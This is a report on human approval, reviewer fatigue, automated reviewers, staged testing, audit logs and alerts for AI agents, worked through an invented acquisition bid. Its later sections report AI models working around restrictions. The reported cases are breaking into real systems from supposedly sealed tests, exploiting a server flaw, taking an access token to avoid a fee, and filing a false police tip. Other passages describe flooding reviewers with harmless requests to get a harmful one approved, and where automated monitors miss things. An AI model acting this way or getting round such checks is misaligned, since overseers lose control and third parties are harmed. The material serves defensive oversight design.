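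The agent needs the reason for a rejection, or it may propose the same thing again. It may also try another route, such as emailing the letter after an approver has refused the upload. *Agentao* (2026), a harness design, returns each refusal to the model with an instruction not to retry the action by other means. This makes a workaround less likely but cannot prevent one, so the email tool needs its own approval check. A new request should show any earlier refusal, because otherwise the agent could keep asking different approvers until one accepted.

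### Approving a plan or each action

Approving a plan saves time because one decision covers many steps. Devin, for example, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Plan approval works well for reading and drafting on a deal, where an associate can approve "compare all supplier contracts and list the ones that end on a sale" without seeing every search.

Approving only the plan works badly for messages, because their text has not been written yet. "Email the seller's lawyers about the supplier contracts" could lead to a harmless question or one that reveals the buyer's main worry. The person should approve the plan at the start and the text of each message before the agent sends it.

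Several finished messages can share one approval if the approver sees all of them. EU payment rules treat batches similarly. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* records that the authentication code for a batch must be specific to its total amount and to the specified payees. For ten questions to the seller's lawyers, the harness could compute one hash over all ten texts and their recipients, so that adding an eleventh question would cancel the approval.

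An approver may want to accept some actions and refuse others. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, each paused action needs its own decision, and by default the software matches decisions to actions by their order. If the firm's screen sorts pending emails by urgency and returns the decisions in that order, an approval could attach to the wrong email. Labeling each decision with the hash of its action is safer.

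### Waiting or continuing with other work

While the approvers read the offer, the agent could wait or carry on with other tasks. Pan and Hou's system lets it continue and notifies it when the decision arrives. This is efficient if the other work does not depend on the decision. The agent could review supplier contracts, but it should not draft a press release as if the offer had been submitted.

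A pause may also fail to stop every pending action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in all five tested frameworks with an approval gate before execution, the gate paused only its own branch of the work, and an action in a parallel branch could still run. If the agent proposed uploading a letter and also emailing it, the email might go out before anyone had decided on the upload. Every action that needs approval must therefore have its own block.

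Long waits also tie up computing capacity. Choi and Joshi (2026), in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, found that keeping paused runs ready in a graphics processor's memory could reduce the processor's useful output on active requests by 41 per cent. Removing the runs from memory made resuming them nearly ten times slower. A slower restart hardly matters after a partner has taken two hours to reply, so the firm can save the run and free the memory. OpenAI's *Human in the loop* describes storing pending work in a database for this purpose.

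### When nobody answers

When an agent requests approval to message an outsider or take a binding action, no reply should count as a refusal. If the harness sent an offer after an hour without a reply, a missed notification would have the same effect as an approval.

Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* describes a workflow that can hold an approval request for months. That is too long for an offer based on this week's accounts, so each request needs an expiry time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes another option, which is to pass the decision to a higher authority while the agent stays suspended. The higher authority must meet the same conditions as the original approver.

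For a bid due at 5:00 p.m., the harness could send the request at noon, alert the named deputies at 2:00 and have the associate start phoning people at 3:00. The request would expire at 4:30. If the second approver accepts at 4:40, the harness should check the letter again and ask both approvers to confirm the current version, rather than revive the expired request. If the software fails, someone can upload the letter by hand, but only after the same two people have approved it.

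## How well people review, and how much they can review

An approval gate can hold an action until a person decides, but it cannot ensure that the person reads carefully. Regulators and bar associations rely heavily on human review, but there is little direct evidence of how many of an agent's mistakes reviewers catch. Most of that evidence comes from software development, where people have been approving agents' actions in large numbers for longer than deal teams have.

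### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment and answered its requests for permission to run commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

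The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
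| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The published numbers are consistent, since 143 − 6 and 937 − 800 both give 137, the number of commands that both the testers and the automated reviewer stopped. Adding a person to the automated reviewer would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If testers had refused the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through at their overall rate of 13.6 per cent, they would have stopped about 16. They stopped 6, so they were not an independent second check. This suggests that commands the software missed were also harder for people to spot.

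Testers also showed approval fatigue, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed the same.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's requests. This proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer might approve just as many. However, people reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. They seem to think harder about a plan than about a single command, although they may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

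Many users also avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Without an automated reviewer, these users would realistically have had no review.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to identify serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. Users had chosen their own settings, so some of the gap may come from differences in the users and their tasks.

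### What the automated reviewer sees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the reviewer, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has opened. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, and stops instructions hidden in the documents from reaching the reviewer directly.

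The check has two stages. A fast first pass answers only "block" or "allow", and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second pass reasons through the case before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second pass cut wrongful blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the second pass raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

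In the invented deal, this kind of reviewer could probably stop an email that nobody had asked for. It would be much less useful for checking an offer letter, because it cannot compare the letter with the accounts or the board's resolution. If the associate typed 180 million euros by mistake, the letter would match the instruction and pass. A firm would need a second automated check that reads the sources, and that check would be exposed to any hidden instructions in them.

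Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Outside researchers have got harmful actions past its automated reviewer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the reviewer is better than asking people to confirm every few steps, but points to the 11 per cent of commands it missed and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

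### How far this applies to deals

A deal team might do better than the testers, who had no stake in the code, no client to protect and no career at risk. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, a week before making it the default on several plans. And an automated reviewer can learn to recognise a clearly dangerous command more easily than a wrong earnings figure, which looks much like a right one.

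People did better in a study of requests closer to office work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and spending. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions and took about 142 seconds in total to make all 18 decisions.

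For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants still approved those seven 46 per cent of the time, so referring the right requests to a person is not enough. A third group wrote standing rules but chose "ask me" for 81 per cent of them, and blocked only about 40 per cent of the actions that went too far.

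Even expert reviewers can miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who rated teaching videos with help from AI. The experts caught 44 per cent of planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of correct outputs. They often noticed an error without acting on it. When the AI's output contained a planted error, they revised their rating only 21 per cent of the time.

| Study | Who reviewed | Share of items that were wrong | Share of wrong items caught |
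|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers approving code commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| *EduPanel* | Experts rating teaching videos | About 25% | 44% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers with a conventional approval prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan | People outside software approving every action | 39% | 59.6% |

Errors were common in every study except Anthropic's. Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as they should be on a deal, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

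Few such figures exist for legal work. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI and found that they require careful review without evidence on how often or how badly legal tools fail, or how likely a reviewer is to notice. Williams also distinguishes errors that appear in a document, such as an invented case, from omissions. A lawyer can look up an invented case, but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. Leaving out the stock exception in Schedule 4 would be an omission.

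Banks have some experience with excessive warnings. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader meant to create a $58 million basket of shares but created one worth $444 billion. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* records that the order set off 711 alerts in a pop-up that showed 18 lines at a time. No trader could override the 65 alerts that were hard blocks, but the trader could dismiss the rest without reading them all. According to FIN (2024), a financial news site, Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of the order, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it. UK regulators fined the firm more than £60 million for failures in its trading controls over four years. The hard blocks worked whether or not anyone read them, which is a good reason to have software enforce the board's price limit.

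Adding reviewers does not necessarily help, because they can all make the same mistake. Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* describes how Citi accidentally sent about $894 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Three employees had to review and approve the transaction, and all three held the same mistaken belief about how to enter it. In the invented deal, the second approver should take the price from the board's resolution rather than from the first approver or the letter.

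### Habit or earned trust

Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8 per cent in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. But the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

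Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the code was usually good, they may have had a growing backlog, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because reviewers have less to object to in code they approve, and better code needs fewer comments. The code may have improved during the study, since the agents received updates, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

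Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Approval of the agents' code may have risen because the agents had earned more trust, or because reviewers had stopped checking their work. A deal team that sees its approval rate rise can't tell from the rate alone which of these has happened.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more hopeful account. New users let the coding agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

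The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a less favourable view, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of these interruptions may not have prevented any harm. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

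Watching an agent and interrupting it works best when someone can undo its mistakes. It suits redrafting the price clause, because the associate can stop the agent and restore the old text. It is a poor way to control emails to the seller, because the agent may send one before the associate reacts.

### When more approvals make the work less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. After ℓ requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

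r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of requests that the reviewer can handle before getting tired. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60 per cent of them at the 45th, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately difficult. With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64 per cent that a model scored as riskiest let 42 per cent through. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72 per cent, which let 22 per cent of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39 per cent when every action was sent. Sending fewer harmless actions left the reviewer more attention for the dangerous ones.

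An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system asked for approval of nearly all routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the harmful one approved 40 per cent of the time. When it asked about only a quarter of them, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions to succeed. A seller could unintentionally have the same effect by asking hundreds of questions that each need an approved reply.

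These results follow from Turan's assumptions about fatigue, not from tests on people. The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. Asking less often helps only if the requests exceed the reviewer's capacity, so a team that gets ten requests a day has no reason, based on these results, to skip reviewing any.

### Which decisions to leave to people

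The evidence on fatigue favours giving people fewer, more important decisions. One way to do this is to hold back an agent's changes and show them together. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that keeps an agent's edits separate until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without it, with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

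The deal team could review a day's changes to the valuation in the same way, since nothing depends on them until the evening. The list of changes has to be short enough to read, or it will have the same problem as the pop-up with 711 alerts.

Automated reviewers vary a good deal in how many errors they find, so a firm should be cautious about leaving the rest of the review to a model. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so using different models can help considerably. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also accumulate when a firm combines several systems.

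An automated reviewer can also check an agent's work too lightly. One wrong number in its instructions could remove most of the protection it provides without anyone noticing. In *Counting the Bandages*, a model checked AI-written briefs against companies' filings. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none.

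People on a deal also know things that aren't in any log. A partner may have heard by phone from the buyer's director that the financing is about to change, and would reject an email that would pass any software check. The 6 extra catches in Anthropic's study are therefore weak evidence of how much an informed reviewer would add. Legal duties that call for human review also still apply.

A sensible arrangement is for automated reviewers to check every action while people focus on messages to outsiders and binding actions. But people who only supervise may lose the ability to judge the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this risk to the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails.

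Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise a series of actions as they happen. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because tired people don't read them closely. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI use, so the size of the effect on deal teams is uncertain.

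### Limiting the load and testing the reviewers

No study gives a safe number of approvals per day for deal work, so a firm has to start with the time that a proper review takes. *Counting the Bandages* uses a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. A reviewer who checks a document for V minutes finds an error in it with probability:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time a reviewer needs to find an error. If κ is 5 minutes, half a minute of checking finds about 10 per cent of errors, 5 minutes finds 63 per cent and 10 minutes finds 86 per cent. The formula assumes steady attention and an error that the reviewer could eventually find, so it overestimates the share of omissions that reviewers find.

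A reviewer with an hour a day could therefore spend 10 minutes on each of six messages, so the daily limit would be six. Once the reviewer reaches it, the harness should send further requests to a named deputy or hold them until the next day. The firm should not raise the limit during busy periods, because reviewers are most likely to be tired then.

The firm can test whether its reviews work by planting known errors. On the invented deal, these might include a wrong price, the wrong lawyer named Schmidt as the recipient, a figure from the buyer's secret papers and a missing exception. The harness must block the planted version even if the reviewer approves it, and then show the reviewer the real one. The log should mark the planted version as a test so that an examiner does not mistake it for a real message. Planting too many errors would make reviewers more alert than usual, and the test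 would overstate how well they normally catch errors.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate with planted errors takes time. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the best estimate of the rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. At two planted errors a week, 20 take ten weeks, so the firm should combine results across deals. Nobody should plant an error in the last few hours before a bid.

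Time per decision and the rejection rate give earlier but weaker signs of rubber-stamping, or approving without real review. The firm should time each decision from when the reviewer opens the request, since the longer waits that Yu and colleagues report may only mean that requests sat in a queue. Approving a two-page letter after 20 seconds is suspicious. A falling rejection rate may be good or bad, and the firm can tell which by checking whether the reviewer still catches planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake.

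Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance. People can also game them, for example by leaving a letter open over lunch to appear thorough. The firm should respond to poor results with a break, a change of reviewer or more training, and should not use them in pay decisions. It should also consider what reviewers gain from approving. Advisers often earn most of their fee only if the deal closes, so at least one approver of an offer should have no share in that fee.

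Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person look into long runs of approvals. On a deal, a new reviewer will not know what the seller has already heard, and each one adds a name to the list of people with inside information. Two or three reviewers who alternate weekly, with a written handover, would be a reasonable compromise. Reviewers also need to keep doing deal work themselves. Once a month, each might redraft a clause or rebuild part of a valuation without the agent, then compare the result with the agent's version.

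### A week's load on the invented deal

Suppose the agent proposes 792 actions in the week before the bid: 600 searches and document openings, 150 internal edits, 40 messages to outsiders and 2 binding actions. Two reviewers, neither of whom instructs the agent, each have an hour a day for review, or 10 hours a week between them. They could be required to approve every action, or they could follow the action tiers, checking a tenth of the edits and approving only the messages and binding actions.

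| | Approve everything | Approve by tier |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and openings | 600 decisions | None |
| Internal edits | 150 | 15, checked afterwards |
| Messages to outsiders | 40 | 40 |
| Binding actions, with two approvers each | 4 | 4 |
| Total decisions | 794 | 59 |
| Decisions per reviewer per day | 79 | 6 |
| Time for each message | 45 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Total time | 10 hours | 9 hours 55 minutes |
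| Chance of catching an error in a message | 14% | 86% |

The tiered total includes 5 minutes for each edit and 30 minutes for each approval of a binding action. If, as before, 1 per cent of messages contain an error and each error costs 50,000 euros, the expected loss for the week without review is 20,000 euros. Approving everything reduces the loss to about 17,200 euros. Approving by tier takes almost the same time and reduces it to about 2,700 euros.

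The tiered policy catches fewer mistakes in internal edits. If 3 per cent of these edits are wrong and each mistake costs 100 euros, this adds about 35 euros to the expected loss. The loss could be larger if a wrong valuation figure spread to later documents, but reviewers would then have another chance to catch it in the messages and the offer.

The catch rates assume that finding an error takes 5 minutes. If it took 20 minutes, reviewers would catch about 4 per cent of errors in messages under the first policy and 39 per cent under the second. Two planted errors a week would take another 20 minutes. An automated reviewer could also check all 792 actions. It would wrongly block about three of them at the 0.4 per cent rate from Anthropic's coding data.

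Messages will not arrive evenly. If 16 of the 40 fall on the day before the bid, reviewing them will take 160 minutes, but the two reviewers have 120 minutes between them, enough for 12. A deputy should review the other four. The associate could also combine routine questions to the seller's lawyers into one email, but the reviewer would still need time to read every question.

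## Testing, release, monitoring and shutdown

Even a reviewer who spends ten minutes on every message will miss some errors, so a firm should measure how often its agent makes errors before letting it act. It can test the agent in four stages. The agent first replays closed deals, then works alongside a live team without the power to act (shadow mode), then edits internal files, and finally takes outside actions that people have approved.

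The firm in the invented deal might use the rules below. No regulator sets their thresholds. A firm should choose its own before testing starts, because relaxing a threshold is tempting after a disappointing result.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Needed to move up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Work on copies of closed deals, cut off from live systems | 300 tasks from at least 30 deals with no serious failure; no leaks in the access tests | A serious failure; the count restarts after the fix |
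| Shadow mode | Read copies of live documents and write proposals that only evaluators see | 300 proposed messages across four live deals with no serious failure | A serious failure, or a type of task missing from the replays (back to replay) |
| Internal edits | Change working copies and save drafts | Three months with errors in under 3 per cent of sampled edits; successful shutdown and restore drills; reviewers who catch planted errors | An edit outside the permitted folders, or an error that spread before anyone noticed (back to shadow mode) |
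| Approved outside actions | Send messages after one approval and, later, submit offers after two | No further stage | Any action without a valid approval, or a secret in a proposed message (back to internal edits) |

A failure is serious if it would give confidential information to the wrong party, misstate a price or term, commit the firm or its client, or omit something that changes the advice. Evaluators should count such a failure even if an approver would probably have caught it.

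The agent does not submit offers alone at any stage, because a deal team sends too few offers to show that the agent's error rate is low enough.

### Replaying closed deals

In a replay, the tester gives the agent a finished deal's documents in the order they arrived. The agent works with copies of the archive, mailbox and data room that contain nothing later than a chosen date, since it could otherwise look up the signed agreement. Deals that never became public make better tests, because the model's training data may include accounts of well-known deals.

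An experienced banker or lawyer then compares the agent's work with the team's, ideally without knowing which is which. Someone else should review any disagreement, because the team may have been wrong.

The tester should add some traps, such as a superseded draft, an exception in a distant schedule, two recipients with the same surname and a hidden instruction in a supplier contract. Ordinary deals may contain few of these, so the tester should count the trap results separately and not use them to estimate the failure rate on normal work.

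Replaying a past deal cannot test a negotiation well, because nobody knows how the seller's lawyers would have answered a question that the agent asks but the real team never did. The firm also needs to check that it is allowed to use clients' papers from past deals for testing, and it may have had to destroy some of them.

The test environment must really be closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later check that found other configuration mistakes that models had made use of, though none of these led to a break-in outside the test environment.

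The same mistake on a replay could send a four-year-old offer to a real seller. Before loading any documents, the tester should try to send an email and open a website from inside the environment, and confirm that both attempts fail.

### Working beside a live team

In shadow mode, the agent works on a current deal and proposes edits and messages, but the harness executes none of them. The agent reads copies of documents the team has already downloaded, so it adds nothing to the seller's log of who opened which documents.

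The deal team should finish its own work before seeing the agent's version. If the team reads the agent's draft first, the two versions will tend to agree, and the comparison will show little. An evaluator outside the team can read both as they arrive. If the agent finds something important that the team missed, the evaluator should tell the team at once and exclude that task from the comparison.

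Shadow mode covers things a replay leaves out, such as half-finished files, contradictory instructions and a seller who changes the timetable. But it cannot test how the other side reacts to the agent's messages, so the final stage should begin with routine questions to the seller's lawyers and leave notes about price until later.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a run has 40 steps and the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of an error-free run is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the agent would have to get each step right 99.87 per cent of the time.

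Checking an agent's work during a run can help more than using a slightly better model. Suppose an agent gets 98 per cent of steps right in a 40-step run. Software checks each block of ten steps, finds 80 per cent of faulty blocks, never rejects a good one, and has the agent redo each rejected block once. Each block then ends up right about 94 per cent of the time, and the whole run 77 per cent of the time. Without the checks, the agent would need to get 99.35 per cent of steps right to match that result.

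The 3/n rule, used earlier for offer letters, comes from a similar calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate, p, is found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. With 300 clean runs, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. With 20 clean runs, the exact equation only rules out rates above about 14 per cent.

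One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the firm would need about 475 runs in total to support the same 1 per cent bound. If it fixes the fault, it can't count the earlier runs, because they tested a different agent.

A rule of no failures also rejects good agents. An agent that fails once in 500 runs has a fifth of the 1 per cent target failure rate, yet it has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Rejecting some good agents is reasonable for the sake of safety before an agent contacts outsiders. For internal edits, which people can undo, the firm can accept some errors.

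### Why real deals break the assumptions

Neither calculation fits a deal very well, because errors are not independent. Step-by-step reliability is therefore a rough guide, and the firm should measure how reliably the agent completes whole tasks.

Test runs from the same deal also tend to succeed or fail together. If the agent misreads one seller's unusual accounts, it will probably misread them in every task on that deal. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of runs:

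n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks per deal and ρ measures how closely results within a deal move together, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3, 300 tasks from ten deals count as about 31 independent tasks, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to nearly 10. If the same 300 tasks are spread over 30 deals, they count as about 81, and the bound is 3.7 per cent. Adding deals is therefore much more useful than repeating tasks on the same deals. A clean record contains no failures from which to estimate ρ, so the firm has to assume a value.

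Evaluators also miss failures. If they notice only 60 per cent of them, 300 runs with no detected failures support an upper bound of 1.7 per cent on the failure rate, and even that assumes the runs are independent.

The next deal may also differ from past ones. A set of closed deals excludes the many that collapsed, which may have had the worst documents and the most hostile counterparties.

### Public benchmarks

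Public benchmarks can help a firm decide which models to test. Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark tests models on research questions about companies' public filings, with answers graded against experts' work. Mercor's APEX-Agents tests agents on investment banking, consulting and corporate law tasks in simulated workplaces with files and tools.

Benchmark scores go out of date quickly. A score of 64.37 per cent on the Finance Agent test dates from May 2026, and the best model on APEX-Agents passed 24.0 per cent of tasks on the first attempt when Mercor launched the benchmark in January. Several generations of models have appeared since, so neither score describes what an agent can do now. A firm should take the current score from the benchmark's leaderboard on the day it chooses a model.

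It should also check what counts as a pass. On APEX-Agents, work passes only if it meets every criterion an expert has set. A redraft of the price clause that met nine criteria out of ten would fail, whereas a test with partial credit might give it 90 per cent. The strict rule suits deals better, because the missing item could be the stock exception in Schedule 4. The score for the first attempt also matters more than the best score from several, since a deal team will not usually know which attempt is best.

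Even a high benchmark score leaves considerable risk. An agent that passes 95 per cent of tasks has about a 60 per cent chance of getting ten independent tasks all right. The benchmark will also have used a different harness and archive from the firm's, so the firm can use scores to choose which models to test in the replays, but it still needs to run them.

### The false police tip

A failure can go unnoticed for weeks after a test ends. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The site marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

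According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered its model's false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days it took to notify them, so better monitoring would have saved far more time than faster reporting.

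The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A list of prohibited actions, like a list of forbidden files, covers only what somebody thought of. If the harness had let the model read pages but blocked every submission, the gap in the instructions would not have mattered.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the tip in one of four categories of unintended action. The others are exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

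Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, when it could not reach a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5, during a statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

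Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic treats the police tip differently, because Claude seems only to have been producing example text. Persistence is the greater worry on a deal. An agent that cannot open the clean team's price file might find the same prices in an email attachment, or use a password that someone left in a spreadsheet. More capable models may be better at finding such routes, so a higher benchmark score is no reason to relax access rules.

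Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company began changing its training too. Anthropic acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough. New software blocked all the known cases in tests, which is a necessary result but a weak one because the next case may look different.

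These examples come from evaluations and internal projects, not deals, and there are too few to estimate a failure rate. But they show that a company with unusual expertise in its own models can miss an outside action for more than two months.

### What the audit log must contain

The log should let someone who was not on the deal reconstruct what happened. For each run, it needs:

- the person who started it, their exact instruction, and the agent's own identity;
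- the versions of the model, harness, skills and tools, with all settings;
- every document and saved note that entered the model's input;
- every proposed tool call with its exact inputs, including those that the harness blocked;
- the result of each check, and each approval with the screen that the approver saw;
- what the outside system returned, such as a receipt or an error;
- which subagent acted, and which agent created it.

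Blocked calls are worth logging even though they did no harm, because a series of refusals followed by a success may be the clearest sign that the agent got around a restriction. The model's explanations are also worth keeping, though they may not match what it did.

The agent must not be able to edit the log. One way to detect tampering is to give each entry a hash that also depends on the previous one:

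hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If the hash of each log entry also covers the previous entry's hash, changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the compliance team saves a copy of the latest hash each evening, it can detect any later change to the earlier entries.

Checks that rely on the agent's log cannot detect actions missing from it, so the firm should compare the log each day with records the agent does not produce, such as the mail server's list of sent messages and the data room's list of uploads. If an email is on the server's list but not in the log, either the log is incomplete or something else is using the agent's account.

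Anthropic found one of the four break-ins late because its first search was incomplete. That search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and found three cases, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth case, which dated from January, in August while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluation group.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two steps. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model read the 9.2 million records (about 2 per cent) it flagged. The search found the same four cases, and no others as serious. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, and the police tip came to light 19 days later. The search was for more serious incidents, so it might have passed over a web form even if it covered that run.

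A deal team can use the same two steps on a much smaller scale. Simple rules pick out every outside connection, refusal and permission change, and a model or a person reads those entries in full. The firm should first list every place its agents run, because a search will miss anything in logs it doesn't cover.

Record-keeping duties may require the firm to keep the log for a minimum period. The log will contain the client's secrets, so only people cleared for the deal should be able to read it.

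### Alerts that need a response

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it, and Citigroup's pop-up with 711 warnings is a good reason to keep the list short. On the invented deal, the firm might use these:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A message or upload with no valid approval | Stop the agent and call the supervisor |
| An outside connection from an environment that should have none | Stop the agent and call the security team |
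| An attempt to change permissions or read stored passwords | Stop the agent and call the security team |
| A second attempt at a refused action by another route | Stop the run and ask the associate |
| A spending or volume cap reached | Pause the run and ask the associate |
| An approval with no receipt after a few minutes | Ask a person to check with the recipient |
| No log entries from an agent that is still running | Stop the agent until logging resumes |

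All other events can go into a daily summary. The last row is easy to forget because most alerts depend on the log, so they won't fire if the log breaks.

Where possible, the harness should block the action first and then alert someone. Anthropic now has a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic says it blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

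### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

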